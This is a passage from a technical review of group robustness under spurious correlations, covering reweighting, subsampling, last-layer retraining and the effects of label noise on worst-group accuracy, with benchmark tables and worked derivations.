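On the lipstick task, self-training recovers most of the lost average accuracy and keeps nearly all of the worst-group gain, so most of that loss was avoidable. Self-training works less well on the digit task, where it restores average accuracy but also brings back most of the worst-group error. With more labelled digits, the gap between the core and full models shrank, as the theory predicts. In a third task, detecting toxic comments, Khani and Liang attribute part of the loss to biased labels, which more data would not remove.

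### What rebalancing costs

Reweighting and subsampling both give small groups more influence in training, and with unlimited data they would have the same best classifier. With finite data, reweighting uses every example but can lose its effect once a network fits them all. Subsampling still has an effect at that point, but it discards most of the majority-group examples.

The weights fade because of the shape of the logistic loss. For an example that a network classifies correctly with a large margin $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by 62, the weight of a waterbird on land relative to a landbird on land, gives

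$$62\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - 4.1)},$$

so the weight acts like a fixed shift of 4.1 in the margin. The shift matters while margins are small but becomes negligible as gradient descent keeps enlarging them. In a linear model that separates the training data, both ERM and reweighting therefore end at the same maximum-margin classifier, as Sagawa and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation.

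"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" (Sagawa et al., 2020) describes training networks of different widths on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The narrowest could not fit all the training data and reached a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit all of it had better average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. In a similar experiment on Waterbirds, using a linear classifier on random combinations of a pretrained network's features, worst-group accuracy was 73.4% for a small model and at most 57.6% for models that fit all the training data.

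Subsampling reversed the trend, and larger networks did better on both average and worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4% of the images reached 88.9% average and 84.9% worst-group accuracy. The best small network trained on all the images with reweighting reached 88.7% and 74.4%. Discarding 157,000 images therefore did not lower average accuracy in this comparison. But both averages are well below the roughly 95% that ERM reaches on CelebA with the larger ResNet-50, and some of that difference probably comes from the discarded data.

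Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect of subsampling by counting how many examples a network has to memorise. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training examples are exceptions to the spurious correlation, and a noisy core feature gives the wrong answer for 16% of all examples. A network that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise the 300 exceptions, and one that relies on the core feature has to memorise 480 examples. If subsampling reduces the data to 600 examples, half of them exceptions, the numbers become 300 and 96. Training favours the solution that requires less memorisation, so subsampling shifts it from the spurious feature to the core feature.

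Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks, where worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% for subsampling, 78.4% for reweighting and 80.5% for group DRO. When they restricted the search to runs with weak weight decay and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points, reweighting lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.3. These results fit the argument that weights have a lasting effect only if training is limited in some way. The comparison covers only worst-group accuracy, so it can't show how much average accuracy each method lost.

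They also suggest that reweighting with early stopping is a hidden form of subsampling. Balanced sampling draws images at random with replacement, so a short run never sees many of the majority images. They say the network sees 44% of CelebA's majority images in three passes. By their formula, however, it would see 44% after one pass and about 83% after three, if each pass draws as many images as the dataset contains. The resemblance to subsampling is therefore weaker than they suggest.

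Discarding data does the most harm on MultiNLI. A balanced subset keeps about 9,100 of 206,175 sentence pairs, and its worst-group accuracy is 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues argue that because the spurious cue is so mild, a classifier must learn much else about the sentences, which takes data. In the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting lowered average accuracy on MultiNLI from ERM's 82.8% to 81.2% and worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by about as much but greatly improved worst-group accuracy.

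LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied balancing by class, which requires no group labels. They trained large pretrained networks until they nearly fit the data. On CelebA and CivilComments, drawing the rare class more often improved worst-group accuracy at first, as did giving it a larger weight in the loss, but with further training the accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary training. They attribute the drop to overfitting, since the networks see the same few examples repeatedly, such as the blond men in CelebA.

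Cutting the large class down to the size of the small one avoided the collapse on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Landbirds are the large class in Waterbirds, and shrinking that class by a factor of 3.3 leaves only about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues got better results by discarding only part of the large class and then sampling the small class more often.

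In one study, larger pretrained networks usually had higher worst-group accuracy when the class balancing suited the dataset, even among networks that fitted all the training data. This narrows the scope of the 2020 result that larger networks are less accurate on small groups, which came from experiments with ResNet-10s of varying width and a linear classifier on random features.

### Retraining only the last layer

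If small groups suffer because a network never learned the core feature, fixing them requires training the whole network again. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* shows that a much smaller change is often enough. Its method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label, and freeze the rest.
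3. Fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which every group has the same number of examples. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

The balanced data come from the validation set. On Waterbirds, that set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, so DFR has an advantage over methods that use validation data only to choose settings. Fitting the new layer on training examples works less well, probably because the network has already adapted its features to those examples, so they look easier to classify than new ones.

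The frozen features come from ordinary training, so a good result means they already contained the core feature. A clearer test used artificial images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half defined the label, and the digit agreed with it in every training image. The ERM network scored 0% on the worst group, but fitting a new last layer on balanced data gave high worst-group accuracy. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are harder still, this worked only if the digit and label disagreed in some training images.

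*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.9% for ERM and 90.7% for group DRO with early stopping. After the last layer of both networks was retrained, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% for ERM and 89.9% for group DRO. Nearly all of group DRO's advantage therefore came from how its last layer weighted the features, and the result was similar on the paper's other datasets.

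### A frontier that moves

The table below gives each model's average and worst-group accuracy in per cent. The ResNet-50 and BERT rows come from the paper that introduced DFR, and the ConvNeXt and DeBERTa rows come from Izmailov and colleagues. ConvNeXt is a newer image network than ResNet-50, pretrained here on a photograph collection with about 22,000 categories. DeBERTa is a newer language model than BERT.

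| Benchmark | Model and method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, ERM | 98.1 | 74.9 |
| | ResNet-50, group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| | ResNet-50, DFR | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| | ConvNeXt Large, DFR | at least 97.2 | 97.2 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50, ERM | 95.3 | 46.9 |
| | ResNet-50, group DRO | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| | ResNet-50, DFR | 91.3 | 88.3 |
| | ConvNeXt Large, DFR | at least 92.2 | 92.2 |
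| MultiNLI | BERT, ERM | 82.8 | 65.9 |
| | BERT, group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| | BERT, DFR | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| | DeBERTa-Large, ERM | 90.2 | 81.2 |
| | DeBERTa-Large, DFR | at least 84.8 | 84.8 |
| CivilComments | BERT, ERM | 92.1 | 55.6 |
| | BERT, group DRO | 88.9 | 69.9 |
| | BERT, DFR | 87.2 | 70.1 |

Izmailov and colleagues don't report average accuracy for their retrained networks, so the "at least" entries use worst-group accuracy as a lower bound, since an average over groups can't be lower than the worst group. On Waterbirds this bound is enough to settle the comparison. The ConvNeXt network beats both group DRO and DFR on a ResNet-50 by several points on both average and worst-group accuracy, and its average is at most 0.9 points below ERM's. On CelebA the bound is too loose to settle the comparison, because it allows an average as low as 92.2%, about three points below ERM's.

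The clearest improvement on both measures is on MultiNLI, where DeBERTa-Large with ordinary training scores 8.8 points higher than BERT with group DRO in average accuracy and 3.5 points higher in worst-group accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy before retraining tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after it. By contrast, the relation is inverse among models that start from the same pretrained network. Better features improve both measures, while the weighting of fixed features determines which measure benefits more.

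All these results date from 2022 or earlier. They are lower limits on what classifiers can do now, because any combination of average and worst-group accuracy that was possible then is still possible.

When a new classifier beats an old one on both average and worst-group accuracy, the old one's loss of accuracy was avoidable, whatever training method produced the new one. The new result also limits how large an unavoidable trade-off can be. The earlier bound for a rule that makes few errors in every group puts this limit at 2.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.8 on CelebA and 15.2 on MultiNLI. These limits are approximate because the test sets have as few as 180 examples in the worst group. The two image results are also the best among many networks, so luck probably inflated them.

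A shift in the frontier between average and worst-group accuracy is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from a small training set. ConvNeXt's advantage on Waterbirds came largely from its pretraining images, whose categories included many of the benchmark's bird species. These images supplied much of the information that the benchmark's 56 training images of waterbirds on land could not. One ConvNeXt Large that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 94% worst-group accuracy after its last layer was replaced, and training it on Waterbirds first raised this only to 94.3%.

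A frontier that stops moving also doesn't prove that a trade-off is forced, because better features or more data might still shift it. The improvements so far don't rule out a forced loss of a few points on CelebA. If that loss came from wrong labels, pretraining could not remove it, because a better representation of a person's hair doesn't help predict an annotator's mistake.

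## Label noise and the ceiling on small groups

Annotation errors lower worst-group accuracy more than average accuracy, because a mislabelled image also ends up in the wrong group. If that group is small, a few mislabelled images can make up much of it. Random errors can therefore force a trade-off even when the core feature determines the true label perfectly.

### The accuracy of a classifier that is always right

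Take all examples with one value $a$ of the spurious feature, such as all the men in CelebA. Let $\pi$ be the share of them whose true label is 1 (blond), and suppose that the recorded label is wrong with probability $q$, whatever the image shows. A recorded label of 1 can arise in two ways:

- The true label is 1 and the record is right, which happens with probability $\pi(1-q)$.
- The true label is 0 and the record is wrong, which happens with probability $(1-\pi)q$.

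A classifier that always gives the true label matches the record only in the case where the record is right. Its accuracy on the group with recorded label 1 and attribute $a$ is therefore

$$A_1 = \frac{\pi(1-q)}{\pi(1-q) + (1-\pi)q}.$$

When $\pi$ equals $q$, the two kinds of example are equally common and $A_1$ is 50%. These are the values of $A_1$, in per cent, for a few other cases:

| True share of label 1 | 0.1% errors | 1% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
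|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95.3 | 66.9 | 27.9 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 99.1 | 91.7 | 67.9 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 99.7 | 97.1 | 86.4 | 75.0 |
| 50% | 99.9 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |

The same classifier has an average accuracy of $1-q$, so an error rate of 1% lowers its accuracy by one point on average and by 33 points in the group at the top of the table.

### An illustrative example with hair colour

In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) report seeing wrong labels in CelebA. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of men are truly blond and that 1% of labels are flipped at random. Among 10,000 men, 200 are blond and 9,800 are not. The flips change the labels of 2 blond men to "not blond" and of 98 other men to "blond", so 296 men are labelled "blond" and about a third of them aren't.

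The table compares the classifier that is always right with one that calls every blond man blond and also calls 24.9% of the other men blond, chosen at random:

| Measure | Always right | Calls 24.9% of non-blond men blond |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 296 men labelled blond | 66.9% | 75.1% |
| Accuracy on the 9,704 men labelled not blond | 99.98% | 75.1% |
| Accuracy on all men, by recorded label | 99.0% | 75.1% |
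| Accuracy on all men, by true hair colour | 100% | 75.6% |

The guessing classifier gets the true hair colour wrong 2,436 times. About 24 of these mistakes are on men whose labels are also wrong, so they count as correct answers in the small group. These answers raise worst-group accuracy by 8.2 points, even though the classifier is worse at recognising hair colour.

The figure of 24.9% is the one that makes the two group accuracies equal. If the classifier calls a share $r$ of the truly non-blond men blond, its accuracy on the men labelled blond is $A_1 + (1-A_1)\,r$, and on the men labelled not blond it is $A_0(1-r)$, where $A_0$ is the always-right classifier's accuracy on that group. Setting the two equal gives

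$$r = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{1 + A_0 - A_1}, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \frac{A_0}{1 + A_0 - A_1}.$$

No classifier can do better on the worse of these two groups, because the flips are random and nothing in a picture reveals which labels are wrong.

The trade-off is strictly forced. As long as $q$ is below one half, the true label is the best guess at the recorded label for every image, so any departure from it lowers average accuracy. *Understanding Domain Generalization* proves the matching result for training in its appendix. With unlimited data, the classifier with the lowest ordinary loss still favours the true label, and its error rate equals the noise rate. The highest average accuracy therefore comes with a worst-group accuracy of 66.9%. Raising worst-group accuracy to its maximum lowers the average over everyone from 99.0% to 89.0% if men make up 42% of the data, as in CelebA,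 and the answers for women stay correct.

Blond women would hardly be affected. If 24% of women are truly blond, the same 1% rate of label errors leaves the always-right classifier with 96.9% accuracy on women labelled blond. The trade-off disappears when the two labels are equally common within each attribute, because the classifier's accuracy is then $1-q$ in every group.

The formula assumes that label errors occur at random after the attribute is fixed, as when an annotator mislabels a finished photograph. It doesn't cover systematic mistakes, such as calling all dark-blond hair "not blond", because a classifier can learn the pattern and reproduce the recorded labels. It also doesn't fit errors that were already in the labels of Waterbirds or Colored MNIST when the background or colour was chosen, because that choice was based on the recorded label. A landbird wrongly listed as a waterbird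 was as likely to be placed on water as any other "waterbird", so wrong labels aren't concentrated in the small group.

### Errors in test labels and errors in training labels

In the hair-colour example, the errors are in the evaluation labels. They lower the accuracy a correct classifier can get, and no training method can recover the loss. Errors in the training labels don't affect that ceiling, but they change what a network learns. Any loss they cause is avoidable in principle.

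Label errors in training data also affect small groups, and can outnumber the correct examples. Flipping 10% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set relabels about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds. Only about 50 genuine waterbirds on land keep their correct labels, so 87% of the group recorded as "waterbirds on land" is mislabelled. On CelebA, the same flip rate leaves 84% of the group recorded as "blond man" mislabelled. A method that gives extra weight to small groups, or to examples that are hard for a network to fit, then gives extra weight to mislabelled examples.

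In *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of label noise by flipping 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and training a ResNet-50 with several methods. The test labels must have been clean, because ERM averaged 89.3% on Waterbirds at 30% noise, and no classifier could have averaged much above 70% if 30% of the test labels had been flipped.

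Three of the methods need a word of explanation. Just Train Twice trains one network, adds the examples it gets wrong to the training set many times over, and trains a second network on the result. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) guesses each example's group with the help of a few group labels and then runs group DRO. END, which Oh and colleagues propose, resembles Just Train Twice but repeats the examples about which the first network is unsure. Each cell gives average and worst-group accuracy in per cent:

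| Benchmark | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 96.9 / 68.7 | 94.5 / 64.8 | 91.3 / 64.9 | 89.3 / 62.9 |
| | Just Train Twice | 86.5 / 84.6 | 67.0 / 56.5 | 13.5 / 6.0 | 10.7 / 2.7 |
| | SSA | 91.8 / 88.7 | 88.5 / 87.2 | 82.5 / 80.3 | 77.3 / 74.7 |
| | END | 93.4 / 82.8 | 91.4 / 84.2 | 88.7 / 83.2 | 85.4 / 81.8 |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.2 / 48.7 | 92.7 / 47.7 | 89.1 / 48.0 | 85.8 / 48.5 |
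| | Just Train Twice | 91.5 / 82.2 | 81.0 / 74.8 | 35.7 / 24.5 | 25.8 / 15.1 |
| | SSA | 90.6 / 89.9 | 81.1 / 73.5 | 76.7 / 67.4 | 72.9 / 63.2 |
| | END | 88.9 / 82.6 | 89.3 / 79.7 | 90.1 / 81.1 | 89.2 / 77.8 |

ERM loses average accuracy as the noise grows, but its worst-group accuracy, already poor, barely changes. Just Train Twice's average accuracy falls to 13.5%, far below guessing on a task with two classes, so the second network has learned to give the opposite of the right answer. This happens because Oh and colleagues added 50 extra copies of each example the first network misclassified. If the first network fits none of the wrong labels, then at 20% noise the wrong labels carry a total weight of 0.2 × 51 = 10.2, against 0.8 for the right ones.

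They also prove that the problem is general for methods that look for high losses. In a linear model with many features, take the share $\theta$ of examples with the highest errors. The proportion of them that are mislabelled is at least

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\eta}{\theta}\right)$$

minus a term that vanishes as the number of features grows, where $\eta$ is the noise rate. At 20% noise, nearly all of the worst-fitted fifth of the data is mislabelled. Among the examples about which the model is least certain, by contrast, the noise rate is no higher than in the data as a whole, which is the reason for END's design.

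Label noise also affects the comparison between average and worst-group accuracy. On clean CelebA labels, END shows the usual trade-off, with much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM but average accuracy 6.3 points lower. At 30% noise, END beats ERM on both. But at that noise level, ERM with a loss function designed to resist wrong labels reaches 92.0% average accuracy, above END's 89.2%, though its worst-group accuracy is only 52.6%. So END's advantage on both measures is due in large part to how poorly the ordinary loss handles noise.

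### Why noise makes ordinary training lean on the spurious feature

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) extends the memorisation argument to noisy labels. A network that relies on the core feature has to memorise only the mislabelled examples, a fraction $\eta$ of the data. One that relies on a spurious feature that matches the true label in a fraction $\gamma$ of examples has to memorise a fraction $1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta$. This second fraction grows a little more slowly as $\eta$ increases, because a flipped label on a minority example agrees with the spurious feature.

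With 1,000 examples and $\gamma$ = 99%, the counts are:

| Label noise | Core feature: examples to memorise | Spurious feature: examples to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

The core feature's advantage shrinks from ten examples to five at 25% noise and then to nothing. Gradient descent favours small weights, and the theorem in the paper compares the two solutions on that basis. If $C$ is the cost in squared weights of memorising one example, the spurious solution is the smaller one whenever the core feature itself needs at least

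$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

more squared weight than the spurious feature does. Noise lowers this bar, and more data raises it. The theorem compares only two pure solutions, and a trained network can mix them, but it does explain how errors that have nothing to do with the background can push a network towards using it.

A simulation supports this. It used 1,000 examples, five core and five spurious dimensions with equal variance, and 3,000 dimensions of noise. Without label errors, logistic regression classified the minority groups almost perfectly despite the 99% correlation. As label errors increased, minority error rose much faster than majority error, and more data reduced both.

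On Colored MNIST without label noise, ERM scored 97.1% on a test set where the colour usually misleads. It scored 77.8% with 10% noise and 39.5% with 25% noise. Invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a network whose best final layer differs between training environments, scored 73.2% with 25% noise. The gap may overstate the effect of memorisation because the colour in the original dataset follows the flipped label, which gives colour a separate advantage as a predictor.

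Photographs gave no such clear result. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and gave ERM either the four true groups as separate environments, each with equal weight, or two environments that mix the groups. These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Environments | ERM, no flips | ERM, 10% flips | Group DRO, no flips | Group DRO, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
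| Waterbirds | Four groups | 86.7 | 61.4 | 84.9 | 61.9 |
| | Two mixtures | 81.5 | 64.6 | 82.6 | 65.6 |
| CelebA | Four groups | 88.1 | 63.1 | 87.6 | 63.0 |
| | Two mixtures | 71.7 | 65.4 | 71.9 | 61.7 |

Ten per cent label noise removes most or all of the benefit of knowing the groups. The paper's other methods, including those that resist memorisation, do not consistently do better. Its explanation is that pretrained networks memorise less because they need few training steps, and that gender may be harder to learn than hair colour, in which case the theorem's condition fails. That is plausible, but the paper also acknowledges that its search over settings was too narrow for group DRO to match that method's published results.

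### Later methods for noisy training labels

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, studied label noise in the data used to retrain a network's last layer. They trained the original network on clean data and chose settings using a clean held-out set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for SELF, which retrains on the misclassified examples with the highest loss, fell from 92.8% to 7.6% with 10% noise. RAD's, which gives extra weight to the mistakes of a deliberately simple classifier, fell from 91.2% to 19.5% with 30% noise.

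Before retraining, their repair replaces each label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in the network's internal features. RAD then scores 86.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise and 79.5% on CelebA, where it had scored zero. The repair works because a network trained on clean labels places birds of the same class close together, so most neighbours of a mislabelled bird have the right label.

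In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) let the noise affect all of training, and the repaired RAD dropped to 68.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. Group DRO fell from 90.6% without noise to 72.9%, 54.3% and 52.2% at 10%, 20% and 30% noise. The last two figures are close to what the hair-colour calculation predicts if the groups follow the flipped labels. In that case, Group DRO would be optimizing the worst-group score on the corrupted training set, and at 20% noise the classifier with the best such score labels 48% of landbirds on land as waterbirds. But a network that had learned almost nothing would also score near 50%, so the match is only suggestive.

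Jo and colleagues' method compares each training image with clean validation images from the minority groups that have the same label, and gives more weight to training images that are close to them. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" looks unlike the genuine waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. The method still scored 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA at 30% noise. With errors only in the minority groups, at a rate of 60%, it scored 78.3% on Waterbirds, while the repaired RAD scored 7.5%. At that rate most labels in those groups are wrong, so a vote among neighbours tends to confirm the mistake.

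The vote among neighbours and the method of Jo and colleagues both rely on some clean labels, so they are good evidence that errors in training labels cause an avoidable loss of accuracy. They provide no evidence about errors in the labels used for scoring.

### Cleaning the test labels

Correcting the test labels would remove the forced trade-off in the hair-colour example. A classifier that is always right about hair colour would then score 100% in every group. The trade-off therefore comes from scoring against wrong labels and is not evidence about how well classifiers can recognise hair colour.

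Cleaning the labels can also take little work. In the example, an annotator would need to recheck only the 296 men labelled blond and move the 98 mislabelled ones to the non-blond group. The two blond men left among the 9,702 non-blond ones would hardly matter. CelebA's test set has only 180 images labelled as blond men.

The validation labels need correcting too. Most of these methods choose their settings, and often when to stop training, by worst-group accuracy on validation data. With the errors in the example, this rule would select the classifier at 75.1% over the one at 66.9%, even though the first calls a quarter of non-blond men blond. Correcting only the test set would reveal this bad choice but not prevent it. Published results on uncorrected labels have the same weakness, since a method may have gained a few points on a small group by over-predicting its label.

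A label can also be corrected only if the example has a true one. A second look can usually settle whether a man is blond, but a comment that some readers find toxic and others don't may have no true label.

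## When the core feature is itself noisy

Readers can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so its words (the core feature) may make one label more likely without determining it, even if no annotator makes a mistake. If the spurious feature reduces this uncertainty, a classifier that ignores it loses average accuracy. Random label errors don't have this effect, because the spurious feature carries no information about which labels are wrong.

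### Two cues that can each be wrong

The simplest model has two equally common labels and two binary cues. The core cue matches the label with probability $p$ and the spurious cue with probability $r$, both above one half. Given the label, the two cues err independently. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) calls models of this kind "two-bit environments".

When the cues agree, a sensible classifier gives the label that both indicate. When they disagree, either the core cue is right, which happens in a share $p(1-r)$ of all examples, or the spurious cue is right, which happens in a share $r(1-p)$. Suppose that the classifier follows the spurious cue in a share $t$ of the disagreements. Its average accuracy is

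$$pr + (1-t)\,p(1-r) + t\,r(1-p) = p + t\,(r-p).$$

In the majority groups, where the spurious cue is right, the classifier is correct whenever the core cue is right and in a share $t$ of the other cases. That gives $p + t(1-p)$. In the minority groups it is correct only if the core cue is right and it follows that cue, so the worst-group accuracy is

$$p\,(1-t).$$

No other rule can raise worst-group accuracy above $p$. If the four groups were equally common, the spurious cue would match the label half the time and add nothing to the core cue, so no classifier can average more than $p$ over the four groups. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed that average.

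Always following the core cue ($t = 0$) therefore gives the highest possible worst-group accuracy. As long as $r \le p$, it also gives the highest average accuracy, so no trade-off is forced even though the core feature is noisy. Suppose the core cue is right 90% of the time and the spurious cue is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the core cue is right in 69% of cases, so a classifier should still follow it, but with less confidence.

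If $r$ exceeds $p$, the trade-off is forced. The highest average accuracy is $r$, and the classifier that reaches it always follows the spurious cue, so it gets every minority example wrong. The frontier is a straight line, and each point gained in average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by $p/(r-p)$ points.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, which randomly flips a quarter of the labels, fits this model. The digit's shape predicts the label with accuracy $p$ = 75%, and its colour does so with accuracy $r$ = 85% over the two training sets (80% in one and 90% in the other). The frontier runs from 75% on both measures to 85% average and 0% worst-group accuracy, so each point gained in average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points.

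If the colour followed the digit's true class instead of the flipped label, it would carry no information about the flips, and the digit rule would have the highest average accuracy. *Understanding Domain Generalization* treats information missing from an input as a form of label noise. That description fits the 75% limit on the digit rule, but in the paper's model the noise is unrelated to the spurious feature, so the feature can't make up for the missing information.

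Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculate how likely the digit is to indicate the correct label when the digit and the colour disagree. The probability is 25% in the training set where colour and label are more strongly correlated, and 43% in the other training set. In the test set, where the colour usually indicates the wrong label, it is 96%.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives accuracies for trained networks, in per cent. The last two rows follow from the construction of the dataset:

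| Classifier | Training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Digit read perfectly, colour ignored | 75 | 75 |
| Colour alone | 85 | 10 |

No classifier can expect more than 85% on new images from the training distribution, so the network trained with ERM must have memorised some of the flipped labels to reach 87.4%. The network trained on grey images beats invariant risk minimisation in both columns, so invariant risk minimisation lost more accuracy than it had to. The ten-point gap between the colour rule and the digit rule on the training distribution is unavoidable, because no classifier that ignores colour can average more than 75%.

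Recent results come close to this ceiling. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compare methods on a version in which colour and label agree 80% of the time in training. Their method, which penalises a classifier for relying on differences between groups with the same label, reaches 74.1% average and 73.6% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO reaches 73.5% and 73.1%. The 73.6% worst-group accuracy is only 1.4 points below the maximum here, although it would look poor on Waterbirds.

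The same comparison seems to show no trade-off because it averages over a test set where colour is misleading in most images. ERM's average accuracy there is only 38.2%, far enough below one half to imply this, and its worst-group accuracy is 30.9%. On the training distribution, the colour rule would average 80% against the digit rule's 75%, and each point gained in average accuracy would lower worst-group accuracy by 15 points.

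### The versions without this structure

Label noise, not the strength of the correlation, forces the trade-off in Colored MNIST. Ahuja and colleagues built a version with an equally strong correlation but no flipped labels. They colour each digit at random, then keep the image with a probability of 90% (80% in the other training set) if the colour matches the label and 10% (20%) if it doesn't. The digit determines the label, so the frontier is a single point at 100% average and worst-group accuracy.

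They trained networks on both versions with increasing amounts of data and measured the error on a test set in which the colour misleads 90% of the time, in per cent:

| Training images | ERM, no flips | Invariant risk minimisation, no flips | ERM, original | Invariant risk minimisation, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 | 28.9 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 74.7 | 60.4 |
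| 30,000 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 69.9 | 49.6 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 72.0 | 32.8 |

Without flips, ERM's error falls by more than four-fifths as the data grow. On the original data, with flips, it barely changes, because the classifier with the highest average accuracy follows the colour, and more data only bring ERM closer to that classifier. For regression, they prove that ERM keeps using such a feature even with unlimited data. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) similarly finds that, in linear regression with noisy features, more data do not close the gaps in loss between groups.

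How quickly the avoidable error disappears depends on the training set-up. In their 2021 paper on the information bottleneck, Ahuja and colleagues report 60.3% test accuracy for ERM on the version without flips, far below the 92% that the table implies for 60,000 images.

Another of the 2020 versions drops the assumption that the cues err independently. A quarter of the labels are again flipped, but the colour now indicates whether a flip took place, correctly 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other. Colour alone does not help predict the label, since both labels are green equally often. But a classifier that also uses the digit can predict the digit's usual label when the colour indicates no flip and the opposite label otherwise. This rule is right 85% of the time over the two training sets.

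The rule that uses both digit and colour also has the higher worst-group accuracy. A classifier that always trusts the digit is right for 94% of the images whose colour signals no flip but only 35% of the others, while the rule that uses both is right for 94% and 65%. No classifier can do better for either colour, so the training distribution forces no trade-off. Yet the rule would be right only 10% of the time in the test set, where the colour's signal is usually wrong. High worst-group accuracy protects against changes in how common the groups are, but here the relation between digit and label within each group changes too. In experiments on this version, test error was about 70% for ERM and 45% for invariant risk minimisation.

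### A core feature of varying clarity

The two-cue model treats the core feature as equally reliable in every image. In real photographs its reliability varies, since one bird may stand in full view while another is small or blurred. To model this, let the core feature be a number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $m$ for one label ($y = 1$) and $-m$ for the other ($y = -1$). A larger $m$ means a clearer core feature. The spurious cue $s$ is 1 or $-1$ and equals the label with probability $r$, independently of $x$ given the label.

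By Bayes' theorem, the log odds of the two labels are

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1 \mid x, s)}{P(y=-1 \mid x, s)} = 2mx + s\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The classifier with the highest average accuracy answers 1 when this sum is positive, that is, when $x > -s\,k$, with

$$k = \frac{\ln\big(r/(1-r)\big)}{2m}.$$

A classifier that uses only the core feature has its threshold at zero. Adding the spurious cue shifts the threshold by $k$ in favour of the label the cue predicts. Accuracy is then $\Phi(m+k)$ in the majority groups and $\Phi(m-k)$ in the minority groups, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The core-only classifier has accuracy $\Phi(m)$ in all four groups, and by the argument from equally common groups, no classifier has higher worst-group accuracy.

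These are the results when the spurious cue matches the label 95% of the time, in per cent:

| Clarity $m$ | Shift $k$ | Core rule, both measures | Best average classifier, average | Best average classifier, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 84.1 | 96.0 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 97.7 | 99.2 | 89.7 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 99.87 | 99.95 | 99.40 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 99.997 | 99.999 | 99.986 |

Some trade-off is forced in every row, even where the core feature is more reliable than the spurious cue, because $k$ is above zero for any finite $m$. At $m = 2$, the core rule is right 97.7% of the time and the cue only 95%. The two-cue model has no forced trade-off in this case, but one arises here because some inputs lie so close to the threshold that the core feature is little better than chance, and the cue is more accurate on those inputs.

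The trade-off shrinks quickly as the core feature gets clearer. From $m = 2$ to $m = 3$, the gain in average accuracy falls from 1.5 points to about 0.1, and the loss in the worst group falls from 8 points to about 0.5. The cue changes the answer only when $x$ lies between $-k$ and $k$, which happens for 10% of inputs at $m = 2$ and 0.6% at $m = 3$. A trade-off of many points is therefore forced only when the core feature is often ambiguous.

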